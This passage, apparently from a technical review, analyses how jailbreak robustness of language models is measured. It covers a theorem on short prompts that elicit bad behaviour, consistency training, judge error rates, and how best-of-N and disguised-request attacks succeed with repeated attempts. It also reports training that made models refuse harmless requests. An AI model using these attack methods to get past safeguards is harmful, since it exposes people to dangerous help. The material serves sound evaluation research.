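P₋ is a badly behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the weight of P₋, because it is evidence that the model should continue as P₋ would.

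Suppose each sentence of such a prompt is, on average, more likely under P₋ than under P₊ by a factor of at least e^β. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad part have grown from about α to about α × e^(βn). The exponential eventually outweighs any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt which brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's level, with a length in sentences of

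(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) ÷ β

For their Llama models, they estimated that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 18, the bad part has a weight of about one in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4) ÷ 5, or about 4.3 sentences. Making the behaviour another ten times rarer would add less than half a sentence.

The proof assumes that the bad part of the model has some weight, remains distinguishable from the good part as the prompt grows, and keeps behaving badly after *every* prompt. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a model that has learned to recover from harmful text. If recovery training worked at every length, the model might have no part that stayed bad after every prompt. The results at 500 tokens show that current recovery training falls well short of working at every length.

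Wolf and colleagues could not extract P₋ from a real model, so as a substitute they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly. Text sampled from the copy made the original model misbehave after about three sentences, as predicted. The result supports the idea that a prompt can shift a model between patterns of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about requests for dangerous technical help, because the behaviours tested were expressions of attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration.

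The theorem also gives the length of a prompt but not the cost of finding it, which may be very high even for a short prompt. The method in the proof requires samples from the bad part, which an attacker may not have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's comparison of four models, in which the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. The theorem could apply to all four models without explaining that difference.

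For the same reason, the theorem doesn't predict a true plateau. The guaranteed prompt length keeps growing slowly as α shrinks, and the effort needed to find a prompt could grow much faster. Training might also change β. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher in the RLHF model than in the pretrained one, which would shorten the guaranteed prompt if α stayed the same. They treat it as an open conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

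The theorem would not apply to a behaviour that training had removed completely. Moonshot took a step towards this by cutting hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Struppek and colleagues still got harmful help from the model in every area they tested, including cyber attacks, so cutting the data had not removed the behaviour.

### Changing what is trained

If a limit disappears when the developer changes the training method, it came from the method rather than the model. Consistency training is a useful test because it teaches the model to treat a disguised request as it already treats the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) compares two versions of it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models.

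In the simpler version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the developer asks the current model a plain harmful question and saves its refusal. The developer then disguises the question and trains the model to give the saved refusal to the disguised version. Irpan and colleagues kept only questions that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They trained each model on its examples once.

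Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations instead of its words. It minimises

average over positions and layers of ‖activation on disguised prompt − original activation on plain prompt‖²

The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position proved unstable.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table shows the average attack success rate across ClearHarm and a second set of jailbreaks, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

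| Training | Average ASR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The large improvement shows that fine-tuning could make Gemini more robust to these attacks than it had been. It doesn't show that the original safety training had reached a plateau, because Irpan and colleagues did not test more of that training. Some of the jailbreaks in the test had also appeared in the training data, which may explain part of the gain.

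The gain probably didn't come mainly from a new objective either. BCT uses the ordinary supervised loss, and DPO on similar pairs often lowered the attack success rate as much as BCT or more. Supervised training on answers from an older model was sometimes better than BCT and sometimes worse. All three methods trained the model on disguised requests it had been getting wrong. ACT differed most from ordinary fine-tuning and reduced the attack success rate least. For Gemini, the results therefore fit mismatched generalisation better than a limit in the usual loss.

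BCT also depends on how the model already behaves. If the model answers a plain harmful request, BCT will teach it to answer the disguised version too, so Irpan and colleagues filtered those requests out. Both BCT and DPO made Gemini refuse substantially more harmless requests, although the tests contained only 191 such requests and the margins of error are wide. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce these refusals, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

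## How judges, prompts and sample size can hide progress

Training can keep making a model harder to attack after its score stops improving, because the model may have already reached the best score the test allows. In the clearest case, from image classification, the attack changed some test images so much that even people could no longer label them correctly.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

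Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. In the standard test on this dataset, the attacker may change every pixel slightly, and the classifier passes if it still gives the original label. By early 2024, the best classifiers labelled nearly 100% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 71% of attacked ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated whether larger models and more data would close the gap.

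They trained classifiers with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated images, then fitted a formula to the results. For training images of perfect quality, it reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on the test images (a blend of the losses on ordinary and attacked versions), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the fit estimates. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Two ways of fitting gave values for E of 0.48 and 0.52. Bartoldson and colleagues translated 0.48 into an accuracy of about 90% under attack.

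The fit doesn't show why the last 10% is out of reach. Perhaps this kind of training can't teach a model to handle those images, or perhaps nobody could label them. To find out, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best classifier had got wrong out of 10,000. The people got about 64% of them right. If they had also correctly labelled every image the classifier got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, almost the same as the fitted limit.

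Many of the remaining images were impossible to label correctly because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or, in some cases, turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. Excluding the 727 invalid images raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

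The match at 90% is suggestive, but all three people were on the research team, and the fitted limit extrapolates far beyond any model they trained. The invalid images make up only 7% of the test and 28% of the classifier's errors. Most of its errors were real failures, which more scale would fix very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, so the curve would look flat long before it reached the ceiling.

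Their classifier still held the record on the public leaderboard RobustBench in April 2026, at 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) had reported 75.28% after adding an operation to the same classifier and testing it with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. An attack that works around the added operation lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original. The higher figure is still cited, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the modified classifier the most robust on this test.

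### What a judge's errors do to a score

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but the judge of a chat model's answers can be wrong in two ways. Let p be the true ASR. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Real successes make up a share p of all attempts and failures make up the other 1 − p, so

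observed ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.03. If training cuts the true ASR from 5% to 1%, the observed ASR falls from 6.9% to 3.8%. That is a drop of less than half, even though successful attacks have become five times rarer. If more training then stopped every attack, the observed ASR would fall only to 3% on average, which is the judge's FPR and the lowest average it can reach.

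A developer who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true ASR:

p = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

An observed ASR of 3.77% gives a true ASR of (3.77 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 1%. But at low rates the answer depends heavily on the FPR. If the judge's real FPR were 2%, the true ASR would be 2.3%. If it were 4%, the formula would give a negative number. At high rates the same uncertainty hardly matters. An observed ASR of 41.5% corresponds to a true ASR of about 51% if the FPR is 2% and 50% if it is 3%.

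Random variation adds to the problem. With 200 attempts, an observed ASR near 3.8% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and dividing by 0.77 increases this to 1.7. The corrected estimate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be 0% or 4%. The correction removes the judge's average error, but it can't make up for the small number of attempts.

### Error rates in a real evaluation

Timm and colleagues measured these error rates for the judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026. The judge uses three automatic checks, which rate whether an answer complies, whether it addresses the attacker's original goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. An attack counts as a success only if the answer passes all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team (people who attack models to find weaknesses) read 600 answers and decided for themselves whether each attack had succeeded.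 They then did a second, blind review of the 84 answers on which they and the judge had disagreed.

The judge agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of answers. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and flagged 2.3% of the failed ones, but these rates varied by topic. In biology it missed 33% of the real jailbreaks and flagged none of the 20 failed ones. In chemistry it missed 19% and flagged 7.6%. The table shows the formula's results for these rates and for those of the judge in the example above.

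| True ASR | Observed, example judge | Observed, biology | Observed, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 13.3% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% |

A model that was equally robust in both subjects, with a true ASR of 5%, would appear more than three times as vulnerable in chemistry. If training then reduced the true ASR to 1% in both, the biology score would fall by about four-fifths and the chemistry score by only a quarter. The developer might conclude that safety training had stalled in chemistry. (These are small samples. With only 20 failures in biology, the FPR there could be as high as 16%, and the one in chemistry could be anywhere from 3% to 17%.)

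The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrate a judge's floor. The judge flagged two of 100 attempts against it, but people found that neither was a real jailbreak, so the entire observed ASR of 2% came from judge error. People can also be wrong when the ASR is this low. In the first round of labelling, they marked five other GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks that the judge had not flagged, then reversed all five labels on a second look. They re-read only the answers on which they and the judge disagreed, so any mistakes that both had made stayed in the data.

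A developer can't apply these error rates to another evaluation without accounting for its mix of flagged and unflagged answers. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of each. In the final data, 188 of the 194 flagged answers and 58 of the 206 unflagged answers were real jailbreaks. If those rates held in a run where the judge flagged only a quarter of the answers, the unflagged group would be three times as large as the flagged group and contain nearly as many real jailbreaks. The judge would then catch only about half of all real jailbreaks. A validation sample should match the mix of answers in the real evaluation or give more weight to the kind it underrepresents.

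Missed jailbreaks matter most when a score has to cross a threshold, such as the leaderboard's 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. If the judge misses a third of real successes in biology, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models in the main comparison, including two that had many in other subjects. Judge error may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because expert-assembled techniques crossed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. The judge probably also misses some kinds of answer more than others.

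### When judges disagree with each other

Switching judges can change a score more than additional training does. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judge models sort the same 900 answers into refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, using the same instructions. The share of answers labelled compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three lowest figures came from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which researchers often choose because they are free to run and their behaviour doesn't change between studies.

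When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 900 answers from a second chat model, it labelled none as compliant, while Bin Safi's reference judge labelled 128 as compliant. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the answers, because most were clear refusals that any judge would recognise. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise jailbreaks, particularly when a robust model's answers are nearly all refusals.

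The small judges mostly moved compliant answers into the evasion category. This happened often when the harmful content was in a story or a historical account, probably because the instructions described evasion partly in terms of fiction and general overviews. Bin Safi also took the majority of three verdicts on each answer, but this didn't help. No small judge's count of compliant answers changed by more than three.

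This failure is easy to spot. A developer can count how often the judge uses each category, and a judge that labels 180 answers as evasions and none as compliance is worth checking. Bin Safi also proposes a formal rule that flags a judge if it uses a category no more than a third as often as comparable judges do. But the rule applies only when other judges put at least 10% of answers in that category. On one of the four sets of answers, no judge found compliance in more than 8.6%, so the rule gave no result. It would also give no result for a well-trained model with a true ASR of 2%, which is when a developer most needs to know whether the judge is working.

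Bin Safi had no correct labels for the full sets, so the highest figures could be too high, but a small human check suggests they are not. In a sample weighted to match all 900 answers, people found compliance in 27.1% of answers and the reference judge found it in 16.5%.

A judge's error rate can also change during training. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Safety fine-tuning often changes style, for example by adding warnings and apologies. Suppose the true ASR stays at 20% and the FPR at 3%, but a new style lowers the judge's TPR from 0.80 to 0.56. The observed ASR falls from 18.4% to 13.6%, even though the model is no more robust. A new style could also hide a real improvement by making the judge flag more harmless answers.

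Other judges count too many successes. The simplest kind looks for stock refusal phrases and treats any answer without one as a jailbreak. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a rule-based judge barely agreed with three language-model judges, with a kappa between 0.07 and 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). StrongREJECT, which many researchers now use, instead uses a language model to score how much an answer actually helps with the original request. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, switched to it because weaker judges often counted an answer as a success when it neither refused nor gave any harmful help.

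StrongREJECT also makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a version of it to select answers that looked harmful, but human readers found many of them harmless. Four other judges then sorted a balanced set of these answers and did little better than chance. This suggests that judges are poor at doubtful cases, which determine a model's score once it refuses nearly everything else. It doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers, because the selection left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a normal evaluation.

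Attacks that make many attempts give the judge more chances to produce a false positive. If a judge has an FPR of 3% and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts on one request will produce at least one false success 26% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack called Best-of-N, which can try up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack tested, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. The correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. It removes false successes but doesn't account for jailbreaks the judge missed.

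A vote among several judges can't replace human labels, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests in the same study, nearly all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people. A developer choosing one judge to track a very low ASR should probably give the most weight to its FPR, which sets a floor on the measured ASR. The judge that agrees with people most often overall may not be the best choice. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT-based judge had far fewer false positives than Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, but agreed with people less often.

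The most direct way to find the floor is for people to read a sample of flagged and unflagged answers from the latest checkpoint. If most of the flagged answers are harmless, the remaining ASR mainly reflects the judge's errors. Labels from an earlier checkpoint are less useful because the answers may have changed in ways that affect the judge's mistakes.

### Harmless, garbled and familiar prompts

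A test that contains harmless requests can give misleading results even with a perfect judge. Suppose a sensible person would answer six of 200 supposedly harmful requests. A well-trained model will answer them too, and the ASR will stop falling at 3% if the judge treats every answer as harmful help. Further training could still lower the ASR, but only by teaching the model to refuse harmless requests, and the developer would mistake this over-refusal for better robustness.

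Deciding which requests are harmful is difficult even for specialists. A question about getting a gun for a shooting becomes an ordinary question once the stated purpose is removed. Timm and colleagues wanted half of their 360 requests to be harmful whatever the user's purpose, so they had two outside experts rate each of those 180. The experts mostly agreed on biology, nuclear threats and hacking. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. As a further check, Timm and colleagues sent the undisguised requests to the models. Nearly every model flagged nearly every chemistry and explosives request as harmful and declined it. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the models treat the requests as suspicious.

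Disguising a request can also make it unreadable, much as the CIFAR-10 attack destroyed some of the objects in its images. Bin Safi's tests included 100 requests in coded or scrambled form. The reference judge labelled 99 of the answers as non-refusals, but none as compliance. The ASR for this attack would therefore be 99% if every non-refusal counted as a success, but 0% if only harmful help did. Many of the answers were garbled, and the number labelled as non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100 across the eight judges. Safety training would have little effect on either score if the model couldn't decode the requests.

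Small changes in the scoring rules can have a similar effect. Some models respond to a harmful request by answering its opposite, such as explaining how to protect card details when asked how to steal them. When Bin Safi counted these answers as evasions instead of refusals, the share of non-refusals rose by 8.9 percentage points, although the answers hadn't changed. The source of the requests mattered too. Under the same judge, the chat model failed to refuse 58.1% of disguised requests from one public collection and 42.8% from another. Part of that gap came from differences in subject matter, and the rest was small enough to be chance. Still, a developer who changes the request set or scoring rules partway through a project should score the old checkpoints again.

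One possible remedy is to keep only the requests that judges handle well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, keeping the 41 easiest of 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, which is still a high error rate. The smaller test also leaves out the subtle harms that are hardest for judges to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues' approach is better suited to a developer who suspects a ceiling. They had people examine the items that the model still got wrong, removed the invalid ones and recalculated the score. This takes little work when the ASR is low, because there are few successful attacks to read.

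Leaked prompts, the main weakness of static tests, bias the score in the opposite direction. Suppose the true ASR on new prompts is 20%, but 60% of the test prompts have leaked and the model now refuses all of those. The observed ASR is then 0.4 × 20%, or 8%. As more prompts leak, the observed ASR keeps falling. It can reach zero and stay there even if later training makes the model better or worse at resisting new attacks.

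Leakage can happen without anyone cheating, because popular jailbreaks circulate online and end up in training data, and companies block well-known ones on purpose. For this reason, Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, so they usually kept the technique and wrote a new version. To test for leakage, a developer can write new prompts that use the same techniques on the same requests as the published ones, then run both sets on every checkpoint. If the ASR falls on the published prompts but not on the new ones, the model is probably learning the test. A gap at a single checkpoint is weaker evidence, because the new prompts might just be better written.

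### One answer or ten

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and harmful help on the next, but many evaluations record only one answer per prompt. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't always make the answers consistent, since at least two versions of GPT-4 still varied their answers.

Angell and colleagues combined 313 harmful requests with 33 ways of disguising them, sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 models, and collected ten answers to each prompt. For each prompt they recorded the average of the ten StrongREJECT scores, which reflects how reliably the attack works, and the highest score, which shows whether it worked at all.

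An attack's average success rate and its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts can give different impressions of the same training run. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 50% of attempts at every request, and that training reduces this to 20%. The average falls by more than half, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls only from 99.9% to 89%. A developer who recorded only whether any of the ten attempts succeeded would therefore see a much smaller improvement. A developer who recorded one answer per prompt would get an unbiased but noisier estimate of the average.

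Noise depends on how many prompts are borderline. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, of which 80 never work and 20 work half the time. The true ASR is 10%, but with one answer per prompt, the score typically varies by about 2.2 percentage points from run to run. Two runs of the same checkpoint often differ by 3 points or more, which could hide a small improvement or make one appear where there is none. With ten answers per prompt, the typical variation falls to 0.7 points.

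Running the same checkpoint twice is an easy way to measure this noise. A difference between two checkpoints means little if it is no larger than the difference between those two runs. Extra answers to these 100 prompts make the score for them more precise, but they don't show whether another 100 prompts would have given a different result.

### What zero successes can show

When no attack succeeds, it is tempting to report an ASR of 0% and stop testing. But a rare failure can easily escape a small test. If the true ASR is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest ASR that is still reasonably compatible with that result, set this chance to 5%:

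(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no successes in n attempts, the upper 95% limit on the true attack success rate (ASR) is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 attempts and 0.3% after 1,000, and showing that the ASR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Suppose training reduces the true ASR from 1% to 0.1%. A test with 100 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no successes before the training and a 90% chance afterwards, so the measured ASR will often be 0% both times.

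The rule assumes that the judge catches every success. If it catches only a fraction TPR of them, the limit becomes 3/(TPR × n). In FAR.AI's validation, the judge caught two-thirds of real biology jailbreaks. At that rate, no flagged answers in 100 attempts would give a limit of 4.5%.

It also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Ten answers to each of 100 requests make 1,000 attempts, but if the model tends to treat a given request the same way every time, those attempts carry less information than 1,000 separate requests would. If all ten answers are always alike, the limit is still 3%, the same as for 100 attempts. The limit also applies only to the kind of attack tested, so 1,000 failed role-play prompts don't limit how often a different technique could succeed.

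Timm and colleagues apply the same rule to the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Where none of their randomly assembled techniques qualified, they assume that about three might have and calculate what an attacker would have to spend to find one. This gives the same lower bound, $14,200, for every model and subject where the search found no universal jailbreak. A search of this size can't establish a higher bound, so if the next version of one of those models were ten times harder to break, FAR.AI would still report "more than $14,200" unless it also tested more techniques.

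## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt has even a small chance of success, a model that refuses nearly all requests the first time may eventually comply with most of them. How quickly this happens depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, which a test with one attempt per request can't measure.

### From one attempt to many

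Let p_i be the chance that one attempt on request i succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p_i, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success, and averaging over n requests gives

ASR@k = (1/n) × sum over i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

At k = 1, this is the average of the p_i, which is the ordinary ASR. The table shows three invented models that each have an ASR of 1% at one attempt.

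| Chance that one attempt succeeds | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100.0% |
| 10% on a tenth of requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100% on a hundredth of requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given ASR@1, ASR@k is highest when every request is equally vulnerable, and it is never lower than ASR@1. If ASR@1 is 1%, ASR@100 can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

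Real results usually fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong prompt injection attack got past this earlier Anthropic model 4.7% of the time. The rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% and 99%. Some targets were probably much harder than others, although similar attempts would also flatten the curve.

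The formula assumes independent attempts, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that near-copies of one prompt, independently drawn variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from each refusal, which changes p_i between attempts. The paper recommends choosing several values of k before the test and reporting the results for all of them, because a developer who chooses k afterwards can pick a flattering value.

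A single run can supply all of these values. If c out of n attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One success in 100 attempts gives that request an ASR@10 of 10%. This works only up to k = n. Predicting further means making an assumption about requests that never gave way, since their p_i may be zero or just too small to have shown up.

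### Failures that one answer misses

Repeated attempts can get a model to comply with a harmful request even when the request isn't disguised. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five chat models. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Then they turned on the usual randomness and collected 10,000 answers to each request.

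| Model | Harmful, one answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, the number of successful attacks on Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B differed by two out of 313 requests, and the gap grew to almost 150 with 10,000 answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied with one answer but were ten percentage points apart with 10,000.

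An automated judge scored these answers, and its false positives add up over 10,000 attempts, so the figures in the right-hand column may be too high. Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated 50 unchanged requests 100 times each, and a manual check found that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. The paper suggests that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out.

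### An apparent power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how ASR grew as they tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. For most models, the results lay close to a power law:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves −log(ASR), which is the same as taking the square root of the ASR. An ASR of 40% after 100 attempts would grow to 63% after 1,000 and 80% after 10,000.

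Hughes and colleagues fitted this formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR after 10,000. For text prompts, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. They were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR.

The apparent plateau in ASR at large k for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 came from the scoring. The attack stopped on a request as soon as the automated judge flagged an answer. When people later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though the attack hadn't used its remaining attempts.

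### Where the power law comes from

The power law is surprising because it doesn't hold for any single request. If each attempt at request i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p_i)^k, which shrinks exponentially. At p_i = 0.01, it halves every 69 attempts. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, so progress keeps slowing down.

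Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from the 2024 study and found that individual requests did follow the exponential. The power law appeared only in the average, so it had to come from how p_i varied between requests.

When the ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, the share of requests that the attack hasn't broken yet. After k attempts, the attack has broken nearly every request with a p_i well above 1/k and very few with a p_i well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with a p_i below 1/k. As k grows, this share depends on how many requests have a p_i close to zero.

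Suppose that near zero the density of p_i, which describes how common each value is, has the form C × p^(b−1). Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p,

unbroken share ≈ C × ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a constant for fixed b. The sum of many exponentials is a power law with exponent b.

Suppose the share of requests with a p_i below x is √x, which makes b equal to 0.5. Half of the requests then have a p_i above 25%, but about 9% of all requests survive 100 attempts and 0.9% survive 10,000, because the hardest requests have a very small p_i. If every request had a p_i of 25%, practically none would survive 100 attempts.

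Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if p_i has this kind of tail. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data. The attack broke every request within its budget, so the model had no tail of extremely resistant requests, and the share of requests left unbroken fell faster than a power law.

The explanation also suggests that a developer can forecast better by estimating the distribution of p_i and calculating the ASR curve from it than by fitting a line to the curve. On simulated data with a known exponent, estimating the distribution cut the relative error about tenfold.

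### Whether the exponent stays fixed

In 2026, three groups proposed different shapes for the curve at large k. They disagree about the distribution of p_i near zero, where measurements are scarcest.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), which gives a power law with exponent α. They estimate α from n attempts per request and extrapolate from the measured ASR@n:

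ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

If the ASR is 80% after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the unbroken share should fall from 20% to 6.3% after 1,000 attempts, raising the ASR to about 94%.

They tested the Beta method on 159 requests with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The error was 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats the observed success rate on each request as its true p_i. That method assigns p_i = 0 to any request that survived the first 100 attempts, so it predicts that the request will never break. The Beta method's average error is small partly because several true values were near 100%, which left little room for error, but its largest error was still only about 6 points.

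The most effective attack can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text had a lower ASR@1 than a model trained to write adversarial text, but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes reached 92.6% and the trained attacker 75.2%. A developer who chose the attack with the highest ASR@1 would underestimate how often an attacker could succeed given many attempts.

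Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law can give way to something faster. It held when they sent plain requests. When they added text optimised to weaken refusals, the unbroken share on some models followed

unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The power-law exponent is ν, and μ sets how soon the exponential factor takes over. They call this a crossover from polynomial to exponential growth, although it is the share of unbroken requests that shrinks exponentially. They explain the crossover by suggesting that a strong attack has some minimum chance of success per attempt, even on the most resistant request. If that minimum is 1%, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000. They saw the crossover clearly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while attack success on a stronger GPT model stayed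 close to a power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the crossover comes from the size of the test and that the power law was never exact. Any finite set has a hardest request. In a set of 400 whose hardest request has p_i = 0.001, that request will eventually be the only one with a real chance of remaining unbroken. From then on, the unbroken share is about (1/400) × 0.999^k, which is exponential. Adding harder requests would delay the crossover. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets, the smaller ones did cross over sooner.

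The experiments used five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Biroli mostly attacked them by adding random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, which requires access to the model's parameters. The longest tests, on two Qwen2.5 chat models, used 400 requests from the AdvBench collection. Biroli fitted the theory to at most 100 noisy versions of each request and compared its predictions with results for up to 10,000.

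The theory treats a refusal as a barrier that an attempt must cross, which implies that the logarithm of p_i roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely small values than any power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising with k. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Beyond the fitted range, Biroli's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B model.

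The two methods differ less in practice than these factors suggest. On the 3B model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only once the share of requests still unbroken had fallen below 0.1%, which is less than half a request in a set of 400.

The choice of judge matters more. In a blind check of answers from the 3B model, people confirmed only 14% of the successes reported by Biroli's main judge, compared with 79% for a stricter one. About 100 attempts were enough to break even the hardest request according to the main judge, but Biroli estimates that it would take about 20,000 under the stricter one. The theory still predicted the curve well under both judges, but the absolute ASRs are a poor measure of real harm.

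False positives alone could produce a crossover. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, every request has at least a 1% chance of counting as a success on each attempt, however well the model resists. This has the same effect on the curve as the minimum that Halder and colleagues describe.

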